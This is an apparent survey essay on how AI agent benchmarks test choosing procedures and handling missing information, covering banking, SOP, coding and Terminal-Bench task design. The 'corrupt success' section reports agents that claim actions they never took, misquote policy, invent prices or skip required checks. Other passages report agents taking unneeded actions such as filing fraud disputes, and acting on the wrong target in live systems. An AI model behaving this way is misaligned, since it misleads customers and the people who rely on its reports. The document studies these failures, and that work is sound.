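An agent that starts with 19 relevant pages still has to work out which rule applies to the customer, and when. Because that choice remains, we can't conclude that agents mostly choose well and execute badly.

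In one task, a customer called Jordan Chen wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a new savings account, in that order. Each request has its own procedure, but following the procedures in that order fails. The bank won't open a business account for anyone with a closed account on record. Closing the checking account would also leave Chen with only a 12-day-old account, and the bank requires an account at least 14 days old before it will open the new savings account. The agent has to recognise this before it starts, explain it to a customer who thinks it makes sense to close the old accounts first, and open both new accounts before closing the old ones.

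Shi and colleagues had language models explain the failed runs and then grouped the explanations. The largest group, about 23%, consists of inefficient searches and unjustified assumptions. For example, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus, and the agent assumes that they mean credit cards. Another 14.5% involve products that affect each other, as when an agent recommends a savings account with a promotional bonus over one with a higher basic rate. In about 5%, the agent takes steps in the wrong order, as it could easily do with Chen's request. In about 4%, the agent believes the customer when it should check, such as a claim that the bank has approved a dispute that is still under review.

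These groups cover less than half of the failures and combine all the conditions, so they don't show what went wrong in the supplied runs alone. But most of the errors in them are failures to recognize what kind of case it is or which rule takes priority, and few look like clumsy execution. An agent can make many of these errors even with all the right pages in its prompt.

The gap in the table therefore reflects the difficulty of finding documents, and the full difficulty of choosing a workflow is probably greater. Measuring the rest would require a third condition in which the agent is also given the correct sequence of steps. Shi and colleagues print such sequences for three sample tasks, so the experiment would not be hard to set up.

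### Scores since March

By May 2026, the best score had risen to 37.4%, achieved by GPT-5.5. The model passed 20.6% of the tasks on all four attempts. It could choose between a command line and two kinds of search engine.

GPT-5.5 made 9.1 searches per task, compared with 19.4 for GPT-5.2. Shi and colleagues attribute its success to better timing and queries. Weaker agents tend to search once at the start and then work with whatever they found. GPT-5.5 searches again when the conversation changes. For example, when a customer becomes frustrated, it looks for the bank's rules on passing customers to a colleague. Many models also take unnecessary actions, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card.

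The best results on Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* are now just above 50%, with Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. Newer models may score higher, as Alibaba has already replaced Qwen3.8 Max with Qwen4 Max. However, the current version of the benchmark family includes more than 75 repairs to airline, retail and banking tasks, according to EvalScope, a testing tool. Some of the increase could come from these repairs.

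An agent that has to find its own documents now scores higher than the best agent in March did when it was given them. Agents must therefore have become a good deal better at reading and applying the rules, since better searching alone could not raise a model's score above what it gets when given the documents. Neither update tested agents that were given the documents, so it is still unknown how much today's agents lose by having to search.

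### Following a procedure that someone else has chosen

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can follow a procedure that has already been chosen for them. A standard operating procedure (SOP) is an organization's written instructions for one type of case. The benchmark has ten SOPs, for jobs such as classifying dangerous goods, registering patients and inspecting aircraft. Each has between 90 and 327 tasks, for a total of 1,811. The agent receives the procedure and a description of the tools, so it always knows what type of case it has. It still has to follow the right branch, because many steps take the form "if this check fails, do one thing; otherwise, do another".

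A language model drafted the procedures and human experts checked them. The researchers then added background, tangential advice and outdated alternatives to some of them to make them messier, as real ones tend to be. Real procedures can be confusing even without these additions. One clinic's instructions tell staff to verify a patient's insurance in two separate steps without explaining how to do it or why it must be done twice.

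Nandi and colleagues tried two agent designs. One that calls tools directly completed 27% of the tasks, and one that alternates between written reasoning and actions completed 48%. Both had the right procedure and still failed most of the tasks, so the failures didn't come from picking the wrong one. These results agree with the supplied scores at the bank, though they date from mid-2025 and current agents would probably do better.

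For some procedures, the researchers added surplus tools that resembled the right ones. When agents had many more tools than the task required, they called a wrong one nearly 100% of the time, though a wrong call need not ruin the whole attempt. An agent that is given a procedure therefore still has some choices to make. Agents had similar trouble when the right skills were mixed with similar-looking ones.

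A company with ten procedures would also need a way to choose the right one for each new case, which SOP-Bench does not cover. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SOPRAG*, note that research on agents has mostly treated procedures as guidance to give the agent, with little attention to how an agent would find the right one. In their example, an operator reports that a system is overheating but doesn't mention the cause. The right procedure depends on that cause, so matching the operator's words to a title may well produce the wrong document.

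### Knowing the steps

A test can also use procedures without having the model carry them out. *STEPBENCH* (Rahmani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turns each of 6,885 procedures from wikiHow, a website of how-to articles, into five exercises. The model has to pick the last step from four options, pick a missing step, find a step that belongs to a different procedure, put shuffled steps in order, and write the next step.

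Ordering was the hardest of the five. The best model, GPT-5.6-sol, put all the steps in the original order for 63.0% of the procedures. Its score was 86.8% for procedures with two steps and 33.1% for those with nine or more.

This sounds worse than it is. Nine steps can go in 362,880 different orders, and the model gets no credit unless it reproduces the original exactly, even if two of the steps could be swapped without harm. The original may also be wrong. When three people checked each of 200 procedures, a majority approved only 81.5%. GPT-5.6-sol did far better when it wrote its own plan from scratch, with 92.1% free of any error serious enough to prevent success. (A small language model judged the plans, and it agreed with most human annotators 82.5% of the time.)

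Across 14 model configurations, those better at ordering steps also wrote more valid plans, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The models ranged from very small ones to GPT-5.6-sol, so general ability could account for much of this correlation. It also doesn't show whether a model that can order the steps of a particular procedure will write a valid plan for it.

StepBench provides little evidence about workflow selection, because each exercise names the goal, such as finding out how long a Linux computer has been running. In one of the printed errors, however, a small model was asked how to blur the background in a Zoom call and gave instructions for replacing it with a picture. Like the agent that freezes a card when it should cancel it, the model gave a reasonable procedure for a similar task.

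Models may also remember some of these articles. On 214 procedures published in 2026, the share of valid plans was 16.2 points lower on average, and ordering scores were 8.3 points lower. Scores for picking steps and spotting errors hardly changed, which Rahmani and colleagues take as a sign that memory matters little. Their conclusion seems right for those exercises but less certain for writing plans, where a remembered article would help most. The two sets differ in other ways, so the drop doesn't prove that models relied on memory, but it is another reason not to assume that a model that can explain how to make cake flour will know how a particular bank handles a lost card.

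### Right result, broken rules

τ-bench and τ-Knowledge both grade the final database, which is a good way to catch an agent that claims to have done something it hasn't. Microsoft describes an agent that confirmed a guest's special request while the relevant field in the booking stayed empty. A grader that read only the conversation might have passed it.

The opposite problem, which is harder to catch, is that an agent can leave the database in the correct state after misquoting the policy, inventing a price or skipping a required check. Cao and colleagues call this "corrupt success". They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each airline and retail task in τ-bench, then used GPT-5 to judge the transcripts.

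The judge answered six yes-or-no questions about each run:

- Did the agent's actions follow the policy?
- Did it describe the policy accurately?
- Did it do what it claimed to have done?
- Did it report the data correctly?
- Did it respect what the customer wanted?
- Did it answer the customer's questions?

A success stayed a success only if all six answers were yes. In the table, "strict" means the pass rate under this rule.

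| Model | Retail, standard | Retail, strict | Airline, standard | Airline, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

In both retail and airline, about 27% of GPT-5's successes were corrupt, compared with 76% of Mistral's in retail and 78% in airline. The stricter grading also reversed the order of Mistral and Kimi in retail, where Mistral led on the standard score. It cut the share of retail tasks that GPT-5 passed on all four attempts from 58% to 24%, and left neither of the other models above 4%.

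The judge's findings were mostly correct. Cao and colleagues read all 131 corrupt successes from the airline tasks and confirmed between 93.8% and 95.2% of them, depending on the model. Removing the false alarms would lower GPT-5's corrupt-success share on those tasks only from about 27% to 25%. In a separate sample of 150 reported errors, they confirmed 89.3%. Some false alarms came from differences in wording, as when an agent called a payment "forfeited" and the policy's term was "non-refundable".

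But these checks cover only violations that the judge reported. Nobody measured how many it missed, so the true shares could be higher. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, and if it missed more violations in those, rereading the cases it flagged would not reveal that. GPT-5's lead over the other two is therefore less certain than the finding that all three had many corrupt successes.

The strict rule also gives every violation the same weight. A misquoted refund deadline counts as much as an unauthorized cancellation, though a real company would not consider them equally serious.

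Wrong choices of procedure made up a minority of the violations. In the airline runs, actions that broke the policy accounted for 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. False statements about the policy or the data were about as common as these actions for GPT-5, and more common for Kimi and Mistral. Corrupt success is therefore strong evidence that a high τ-bench score overstates how well an agent would serve customers, but weaker evidence that the agent picks the wrong workflow.

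A benchmark can catch some skipped steps without a judge if the procedure requires the agent to record them. In the sample tasks from τ-Knowledge, the agent has to log that it verified the customer's identity, and in the credit card case it also has to log the customer's reason for leaving. If the agent omits a required entry, the final database will be wrong. But the database won't show whether the agent logged a check it never made or told the customer something false.

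Cao and colleagues also found faults in τ-bench itself. Some tasks don't allow for a legitimate alternative solution, so one part of the grader accepts it while another penalizes it. Sometimes the simulated customer confirms an action and ends the conversation in the same message, which prevents the agent from carrying out the action and can produce an accidental success. Princeton University reports its main airline results on a cleaned subset of the 50 tasks, which its page *τ-bench (airline, clean)* describes as a more reliable measure.

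Some doubts remain about the repaired airline tasks. Koren and colleagues had two language models rate from 1 to 10 how well the expected result fitted the customer's request, and the average scores were 3.50 and 4.54. They warn that the ratings are low partly because the tasks specify so little, often giving only the final outcome, such as whether the airline approves a cancellation. This leaves the agent free to reach the outcome in its own way, but gives a grader very little to check the agent's conduct against.

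## What happens when information is removed from the task

The bank and skills experiments changed which documents the agent had, but not the request. Researchers can also start with a clear, complete request, such as a good bug report, and write a second version that omits some details. Then they run the same agent three times: on the full text, on the reduced text, and on the reduced text with a simulated user. The simulated user is a second language model that has the full text and answers the agent's questions.

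The drop from the first run to the second shows how much the missing details were worth to the agent. The rise from the second to the third shows how much of that it can get back by asking. If the third run still falls short of the first, the agent asked too little, asked about the wrong things or made poor use of the answers. (When Deng and colleagues took the list of requirements out of SWE-Bench Pro's prompts, they did the first two runs but had no user for the third.)

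### Missing facts and missing procedures

A request can lack two kinds of information, and a good worker handles them differently. Suppose a customer with three cards asks the bank to freeze "my card". Only the customer knows which one they mean, so the clerk has to ask. The customer also hasn't explained how the bank freezes a card, but the clerk should know the procedure or look it up rather than ask.

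Some facts are more like the procedure in this respect. For example, a programmer can find the name of the file that contains a bug by searching the code, and the person who reported the bug may not know it.

Suri, Mathur and colleagues, in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, similarly distinguish uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's own uncertainty. Asking the user mainly helps with the first.

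Deleting a procedure from the task tests workflow selection directly, because the agent then has to come up with the procedure. Deleting a fact mostly tests the third of the five stages, filling in the details, but it also involves some selection because the agent has to recognize that it should ask before acting.

### Shortened bug reports

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o summarize all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They instructed it to convey the general problem but leave out what an agent would need to solve it. On average, the summaries kept about 18% of the original words. One summary describes "a method" that fails on a certain kind of input, while the original issue names the method.

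The three runs are called Full, Hidden and Interaction. In Full, the agent gets the original issue and the developers' comments from the "hints" field, which the original SWE-bench experiments left out. In Hidden, it gets only the summary. In Interaction, it gets the summary and a prompt that tells it details are missing and that it should ask for them, in at most three messages. GPT-4o plays the user. It has the issue, the comments and the names of the files to change, and replies "I don't have that information" if these don't contain the answer.

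All three prompts also list the steps to follow: explore the repository, write a script that reproduces the error, edit the code, run the script again and think about edge cases. The Hidden run of Ambig-SWE therefore tests how an agent does when it has a procedure for fixing a bug but doesn't know exactly what the bug is.

Every model did better in Interaction than in Hidden, and better still in Full. All of these differences were statistically significant.

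| Model | Solved in Interaction | Interaction score as a share of Full score | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62% | 89% | 4.0 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 55% | – | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 40% | up to 80% | 3.8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28% | up to 80% | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7% | 59% | 4.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5% | 54% | 2.6 |

The percentages solved combine two rates that the paper prints separately, for tasks where the agent asked which files to change and tasks where it didn't. (Another passage gives 46% and 41.8% for the top two models, which doesn't fit those rates.)

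The shares in the third column make the recovery look larger than it is. An agent that solves 50% of tasks in Full, 30% in Hidden and 40% in Interaction reaches 80% of its Full score, but recovers only half of the 20 points it lost in Hidden.

The paper's headline figure is that interaction improves performance by "up to 74%". This is a relative increase from Hidden to Interaction, so an agent that went from solving 20% of tasks to about 35% would have improved by 74%. The figure can't mean 74 percentage points, because no model solved that many tasks in Interaction, and it isn't a comparison with Full, because every model scored highest there.

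How an agent used the answers mattered as much as how many it got. Qwen 3 Coder asked 50% more questions than Claude Sonnet 4 but extracted about the same amount of information. When it learned which files to change, it tended to search the code for them anyway, as if following a fixed routine. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the tasks in which it got the file names and 38% of the others. However, it asked for them in only 9% of tasks, and those may have been easier. The two Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there. DeepSeek-V2 asked immediately, often about details of the code that a user wouldn't know.

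The strongest models also coped fairly well with no answers. Claude Sonnet 4 explored so much more in Hidden, and cost so much more to run, that the researchers tested it on only 100 of the tasks. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes filled in missing details from memory. In one case it recited internet standards on two-digit years and guessed the correct fix. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that some models had seen the data in training, which is likely given what OpenAI later found about SWE-bench Verified. If so, missing details would hurt performance more on a company's private code, which the models would not have seen in training.

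### Noticing that something is missing

Vijayvargiya and colleagues had told agents in the Interaction run that details were missing. In a second experiment, they tested whether agents would notice this without being told. Each agent received either the full issue or the summary, chosen at random, and could ask questions. In a mild prompt, the researchers told agents to ask if anything was unclear, and in a strong one, that success depended on having all the details. They counted a summary as "missed" if the agent asked nothing in its first three turns, and a question about a full issue as needless.

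| Model | Missed, mild prompt | Needless, mild prompt | Missed, strong prompt | Needless, strong prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only Claude Sonnet 4 got better on both counts with the strong prompt. The prompt changed how often most of the others asked questions, but didn't make them much better at telling the two kinds of issue apart. Llama asked about nearly every issue, while DeepSeek-V2 asked less often when the prompt encouraged questions. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, so the researchers had to add a phase to the main experiment in which it could only ask questions.

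These gaps were also easy to spot, because the summaries had lost most of their text. A gap would presumably be harder to spot in a request that lacks only one important detail.

Agents that had to pick skills from a large library did better when the choice was a separate step. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) applies the same idea to missing information. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a shortened version of SWE-bench Verified, it compares a single agent with a system of several agents that separates detecting gaps from writing code. The single agent solved 61.2% of the tasks and the system 69.4%. The system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The abstract says that this closes the gap with agents that have full instructions, but it doesn't give their score, so it's unclear whether the gap was narrowed or eliminated. Some of the 8.2-point gain could also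 come from using several agents instead of one.

Detection is still far from solved. *CONTRA* (2026), published in October, reports that the Ask or Assume method often misses necessary questions. Its method collects many possible questions, then discards those whose answers wouldn't matter. With a limit of five questions, this method struck the best balance between asking necessary questions and avoiding needless ones among the four methods compared. This held for all four models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

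### Goals, constraints, inputs and context

Bug reports are a narrow kind of request. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, delete details from longer tasks, including office work, and sort the details into four kinds:

- **Goal**: what to produce, such as the name, format or contents of a file.
- **Constraint**: the rules for the work, such as a date range, a spending limit or a method.
- **Input**: where the material is, such as which file or database to use.
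- **Context**: background knowledge, such as jargon or a company's formula for overtime pay.

A language model marks the details in a task description, estimates how much each one matters and whether an agent could guess it, and then deletes one or two. The researchers run agents on the new version several times. If the agents always fail, the missing detail is "outcome-critical". If they sometimes succeed and the results vary, it is "divergent". If they reliably work out what was meant, it is "benign". The researchers discard versions that have become a different task. For example, "Find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes a valid request for all users when the ages are removed.

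The final set has 285 versions of tasks from three benchmarks. The table shows the average share of tasks that models solved at least once in three attempts.

| Benchmark | Full text | Details deleted | Deleted, with a user to ask | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (tasks that use many online tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% | 56% |
| TheAgentCompany (work at a simulated software company) | 66% | 30% | 37% | 19% |
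| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% | 33% |

The last column is calculated from the others. It is approximate for the second and third benchmarks because several versions can come from the same task.

The 52-point drop on MCP-Atlas partly reflects how the researchers built the test set. They chose tasks that agents could do, then drew half of the final set from versions that agents had already failed. The drop shows how much a missing detail can matter, but it is weak evidence of how often one does in ordinary requests. The recovery when agents can ask a user is more informative. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of the outcome-critical versions without a user and 70% with one, so it must have asked about the right things most of the time.

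On MCP-Atlas, the same model solved 42% of the versions that lacked part of the goal, 37% of those that lacked a constraint and 41% of those that lacked an input. Access to a user raised each of these rates by 31 to 43 points. When context was missing, the model solved 92%, and access to a user did not raise the rate. The other four models also did far better when context was missing than when any of the other three kinds of information was, solving 75% or more.

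The obvious explanation is that models already have a competent worker's background knowledge. This fits SkillsBench, where written procedures helped least in the fields that models probably knew best. But only 12 of the MCP-Atlas versions lacked context, and an agent can't guess private rules like the bank's in τ-Knowledge.

LHAW mostly measures the effect of missing facts. It also deletes some procedures, because its constraints include "method" and its context includes business rules and how to use particular tools. But the results for each kind of information group these procedures with dates, spending limits and definitions, so they don't show the effect of losing the procedure alone.

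### Do real requests look like this?

One objection to these experiments is that deleting details with a program produces requests nobody would write, and this is plainly true of some tasks. In one LHAW task, the agent has to format a spreadsheet so that all the values are horizontally centered in their cells. After the deletion, it has to make sure that all the values "are in their cells". Another deletion removes the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but the text still asks for a payroll file with columns for names and total earnings, so a payroll clerk would hardly need to ask what to calculate.

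Deleting details from a benchmark task can make the gap too easy to notice. When Pu and colleagues replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file", Gemini 3 Flash solved 19.2% of the tasks, compared with 29.6% when the details were deleted. They suggest that a vague phrase encourages the agent to make a confident guess, while an obvious gap may prompt it to ask. People often write vague phrases, so tests that delete details may understate how much missing information hurts agents.

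Ambig-SWE probably errs in the other direction. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with real issues that reviewers had judged unclear, the real ones contained more code, error messages and steps for reproducing the problem. An error message can help an agent a lot, even if the rest of the report is unclear. The researchers had a good reason not to use the real issues, though, because no verified complete versions exist to compare them with.

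*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original requests for 163 changes to 31 Python and Java projects instead of deleting information from them. The researchers used the discussion, the finished code and the tests to list what each request left unsaid. Language models drafted the lists, and two of the researchers checked every item. The average request left out 4.5 things that mattered. For example, an OpenRefine user reported that importing tab-separated files strips spaces from the ends of values even when trimming is turned off, but didn't mention that the program must go on treating comma-separated files as before.

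Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of an agent program and a model, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. The combinations solved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best solved 49.7%. A judge model, which agreed with human reviewers in 46 of 50 cases, traced each failure to the first stage at which the agent went wrong. In 46.7% of all runs, or about two-thirds of the failures, that stage was understanding the requirements or planning the work. Agents first went wrong by missing requirements in 24.5% to 46.0% of runs, depending on the combination, and by making planning errors in 5.5% to 17.8%.

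So missing information causes trouble in real requests too, though probably less than these numbers suggest. Because the judge attributes each failure to the first mistake, an agent that misses a requirement and also writes bad code counts only as having missed the requirement. Some of the unstated "requirements" may be choices that other programmers would have made differently, like the function name in the Pylint task. SWE-RPG has no run in which the agent gets the list, so we don't know how many more tasks the agent would have solved with it.

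SWE-RPG measures both what only the maintainers knew and what a careful programmer could have found in the code. Agents did worse on some of the second kind. In Codex, they picked up only 42% of the points about how the project organizes and names its code, although the repository often shows these conventions.

The study also compares the agents' plans with reference plans, which comes closer to measuring procedure. In Claude Code, agents identified 79.7% of the right places to edit but only 64.5% of the changes to make there. Agents in OpenCode had by far the lowest planning scores but the highest average rate of solved tasks, so the scores may depend partly on how much of its thinking an agent writes down. The gap in Claude Code therefore does not necessarily show that agents know where to work but not how.

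### Users who always answer

A second objection is that simulated users are too helpful. They read every question, reply at once and never lose patience. The user in Ambig-SWE also knew which files needed changing, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that it may have been more cooperative than a real person. LHAW's user is stricter in one way: it answers only questions about the deleted details and otherwise tells the agent to use its judgment. But telling the agent to use its judgment hints that the question didn't matter. The scores with a simulated user are therefore best read as what asking could achieve under good conditions.

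*Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) makes the simulated user somewhat more lifelike. Each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks starts with a short request based on the issue's title, with the important details removed. Llama 3.3 70B plays a user who has an assigned personality, knows only what the issue says and can't run any code. People checked 120 conversations and found that the user behaved as intended throughout 97.5% of them. That is good evidence that the simulated user stuck to the facts, but it doesn't show that real people would answer so willingly.

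King and Flanigan tested four models with three agent programs. OpenHands, a standard coding agent that could message the user but seldom asked for information, solved 32.9% of the tasks on average. A version designed to ask questions solved 44.1%, and their own agent solved 46.9%. Their agent decides what type of issue the user has before it starts work. For a bug, it might list the actual behavior, the expected behavior and the steps to reproduce it, mark any missing details as "unknown", and then ask the user. Its 2.8-point lead over the simpler question-asking version is an average, and one of the four models did better with the simpler version.

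On a sample of 50 tasks, King and Flanigan also ran their agent with a user who was "not available" after the first message. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 68% to 40% and GPT-5's from 58% to 44%. The agent had the same tools and instructions in both runs, so without the user it again lacked facts. Both models still solved at least two-fifths of the tasks from one vague request. Perhaps the problem was clear from the code, or the models had memorized the issue.

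Agents seem to ask few questions in real use. King and Flanigan cite a study of real coding sessions in which users corrected or rejected the agent's work 44% of the time, while agents asked for clarification only 1% to 2% of the time. Users apparently supplied the missing information after the agent had guessed wrong. This may be reasonable for unreleased code, because the user can just reject the change.

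Leaving information out of a task is much riskier when the agent is working on a live system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests this with 69 families of tasks based on real incidents in live systems. The researchers varied how clearly the request identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do. Unclear targets were the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing. Signs that a mistake would do serious damage had only a weak effect on what they did.

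### Asking too often

Every question interrupts somebody, so the agent that asks the most isn't necessarily the best. The earlier formula gives a rough estimate of how much a question helps. If the agent would guess a missing detail correctly with probability *g*, a correct answer raises its chance of success by (1 − *g*)·(*e* − *w*). With *e* at 0.80 and *w* at 0.05, as before, that is 37.5 percentage points if the agent would guess right half the time and 3.75 points if it would guess right 95% of the time. In the second case, the question may not be worth interrupting a busy person for, unless a wrong guess would do serious harm.

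Models differ a lot in how well they choose their questions. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points from having a user to ask, but Claude asked about half as many questions, so GPT-5.2's extra questions were wasted. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and gained 22 points.

An agent's instructions can change how often it asks the user questions. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that a supervisor was sitting beside it, waiting to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. It asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. Its average progress through the tasks was 39.3% with no user, and rose by 25.6 points with the supervisor and 16.7 with the executive. The supervisor's 142 extra answers therefore added about 9 points.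 Whether that gain justifies the extra questions depends on the value of the work and of the person's time.

Asking too many questions can also make the work worse. In an example from King and Flanigan, a user wanted a program to reject improper inputs, a fix that should take less than 15 minutes. GPT-5-mini asked two useful questions and got it right. GPT-5 sent a long list of questions, and the user answered only two, leaving out the one about what to do with improper inputs. GPT-5 didn't ask again and wrote code that ignored those inputs instead of raising an error.

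### When the procedure is missing

Two studies come closer to testing whether an agent can work out the right procedure. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks on a simulated phone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and shopping. One group of tasks tests whether agents ask for clarification when a request is impossible, contradictory or ambiguous. People wrote these tasks, so the objection about deletion doesn't apply. In one, the user asks for an hour of yoga at 6 p.m. every day for six days. An agent may have to look at the rest of the calendar to discover that this isn't a simple scheduling job. It then has to change procedure, from making the bookings to asking the user what to do.

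GPT-5 with high reasoning effort passed 51.9% of the ambiguous tasks, compared with 69.2% of the tasks that required a clear series of actions. Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning passed 27.3% and 62.1%. The two sets contain different tasks, so we can't attribute the whole gap to ambiguity. GPT-5's score on the ambiguous tasks rose with reasoning effort, from 20.6% at minimal to 39.6% at low and 51.9% at high. Newer models would probably do better.

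Gaia2 doesn't fit neatly into either category, missing facts or missing procedures. The agent doesn't know what the user would prefer, but the benchmark tests whether it recognizes that the obvious procedure no longer applies. That makes Gaia2 one of the better tests of workflow selection, even though no procedure has been removed from the task.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) removed several pieces of information from the tasks in *GDPval*. This OpenAI benchmark consists of work from 44 occupations, such as preparing a report or a spreadsheet, and experts compare the model's version with a professional's without being told which is which. The prompts are normally detailed, though the paper acknowledges that in real life it often takes effort to work out what a task involves.

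To see how much the detail helped, the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. They left out where to find particular data in the attached files, how to approach the problem and exactly how to format the result. The graders judged GPT-5's work to be worse when it had to work these out. Patwardhan and colleagues report that it particularly struggled to figure out the context.

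Of these experiments, this one comes closest to removing the procedure, because an experienced professional would be expected to know "how to approach the problem." But it removed all three kinds of detail from the prompts at once. GPT-5 could have looked up the location of the data, but only the client may have been able to decide the format, and no run included a user for GPT-5 to ask. A cleaner test would delete only the advice on how to do the work and measure how far the score falls.

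## How much a benchmark task should tell the agent

A designer who removes the procedure from a task has to decide how to grade an agent that uses a different one. People can examine the work and debate it, but an automatic grader applies one standard, usually written before any agent has tried the task. If that standard includes something the agent had no way to know, failing the agent is unfair. Writing every requirement into the task avoids this problem, but it leaves the agent less to work out, so the score covers less of the job.

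### The case for a full specification

Anthropic recommends tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict about an attempt, with descriptions that make clear everything the grader checks. In its example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an agent can write a correct script and still fail because the task doesn't say where to save it and the tests check only one location.

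Unclear tasks also make scores less repeatable. Suppose that 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have two reasonable readings, that the tests accept only one, and that agents pick between them at random. An agent that makes no real mistakes will average 90%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points from run to run. The difference between two such agents' scores has a standard deviation of 3.2 points, so they could easily score three points apart despite being equally good.

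The best argument for full specification is probably that it makes failures easier to interpret. If an agent fails a fully specified task with sound tests, it didn't do the work. If the task left a decision open, the failure may mean only that the agent and the task's author decided differently, as OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench found. The developer then doesn't know what to fix. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually broken.

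### The case against coaching

In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) argues that most people write benchmark tasks like prompts, which are meant to help the agent succeed, when they should be testing whether it can. Bercovich, who has written and reviewed tasks for Terminal-Bench since August 2025, compares a good task to an interview question for a principal engineer, who shouldn't need hints. The task's author should describe the end state and leave out the steps, warnings about what might go wrong and any explanation of how the tests work.

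Long instructions can also make a task worse in other ways. Every extra word is a chance to add an ambiguity, or a requirement that the tests don't check. Elaborate output formats lead to what Bercovich calls clerical errors, as when an agent puts a dollar sign in a field where the tests expect a plain number. (Bercovich admits to holding a stronger view on this than the typical Terminal-Bench reviewer.)

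One of Bercovich's own tasks was to install Windows XP in a virtual machine. The instructions name the administrator account, give the network ports for viewing the screen and require the machine to be waiting at the login screen. They don't mention that the installer will stop and wait for mouse clicks unless the agent rebuilds the installation disc with a file that supplies the setup choices in advance, so the agent has to discover this itself.

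Bercovich still agrees with Anthropic that an agent that meets the instructions should pass the tests. Both want the task's author to specify the result, but Bercovich objects to specifying the steps. That distinction resolves most of the disagreement about installing Windows. It doesn't help when the right result depends on choosing the right procedure. In the lost-wallet case from τ-Knowledge, an author who wrote that the card should end up cancelled would have made that choice for the agent.

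### A rule that nobody wrote down

The blogger jonathanpgabor, in *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, asked GPT-5 mini to write a minimal version of git, which tracks changes to code. The result passed some simple tests, but a closer look turned up four problems. Two broke the instructions, and one was a defensible design choice. The fourth was that the program could record and modify files outside the repository, which is dangerous, though the instructions didn't forbid it.

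A hidden test for a rule missing from the instructions would fail the agent for something it had not been told. Adding the rule would make the test fair, but adding every such rule would turn the task into an exercise in following instructions. The post recommends leaving out rules that would be obvious to a human developer and seeing which ones agents miss. With the updated tests, GPT-5.2-codex did better on average than GPT-5 mini, but 75% of its runs still allowed changes outside the repository. That figure comes from only a few runs, and the post gives no rate for GPT-5 mini.

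One reader replied that a reasonable programmer might leave this check out of a first version and add it later, especially without knowing what the program was for. The reader expected agents to do much better if told that it was production code for a valuable business. Adding a sentence like that to the task would be a good experiment, because it would tell the agent the program's purpose without giving away the rule. If agents then added the check, that would suggest they had originally left it out because they thought the user didn't need it, rather than because they didn't know the danger.

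*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts such cases into requirements that the prompt states, requirements that follow from the prompt together with the project's documentation, and behavior that the prompt leaves ambiguous. In one task, the prompt requires a small programming language to support negative steps when assigning to part of an array. An agent's code fails when a program assigns an array to itself in reverse, and the paper counts this against the agent. In another task, a program has to write data to a named file, but the prompt doesn't make clear what should happen if the name contains a colon. The paper treats this as a defect in the prompt.

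The git rule is harder to place, because it follows from general professional knowledge and not from any document in the task.

### What repairs did to Terminal-Bench scores

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have had to settle such questions task by task. Before its release, version 2.0 went through human review, review by language models and attempts to cheat it. Within months, users had filed more than 50 defect reports. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited the 89 tasks and found defects in 28. They released the repaired set as version 2.1.

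In 57% of the defective tasks, the instructions and the tests didn't match. In 43%, outside software or websites had changed since release, and in 29% the limits on time, memory or other resources were too tight. Some tasks had more than one defect.

When a task's instructions don't match its tests, a maintainer can tell the agent more or change the tests. One task asked the agent to speed up a database query, and its tests required the database file to stay byte-for-byte identical. The instructions hadn't mentioned this requirement, so the fix was to add it. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), the same task also asked for a query in one database language while the tests expected another.

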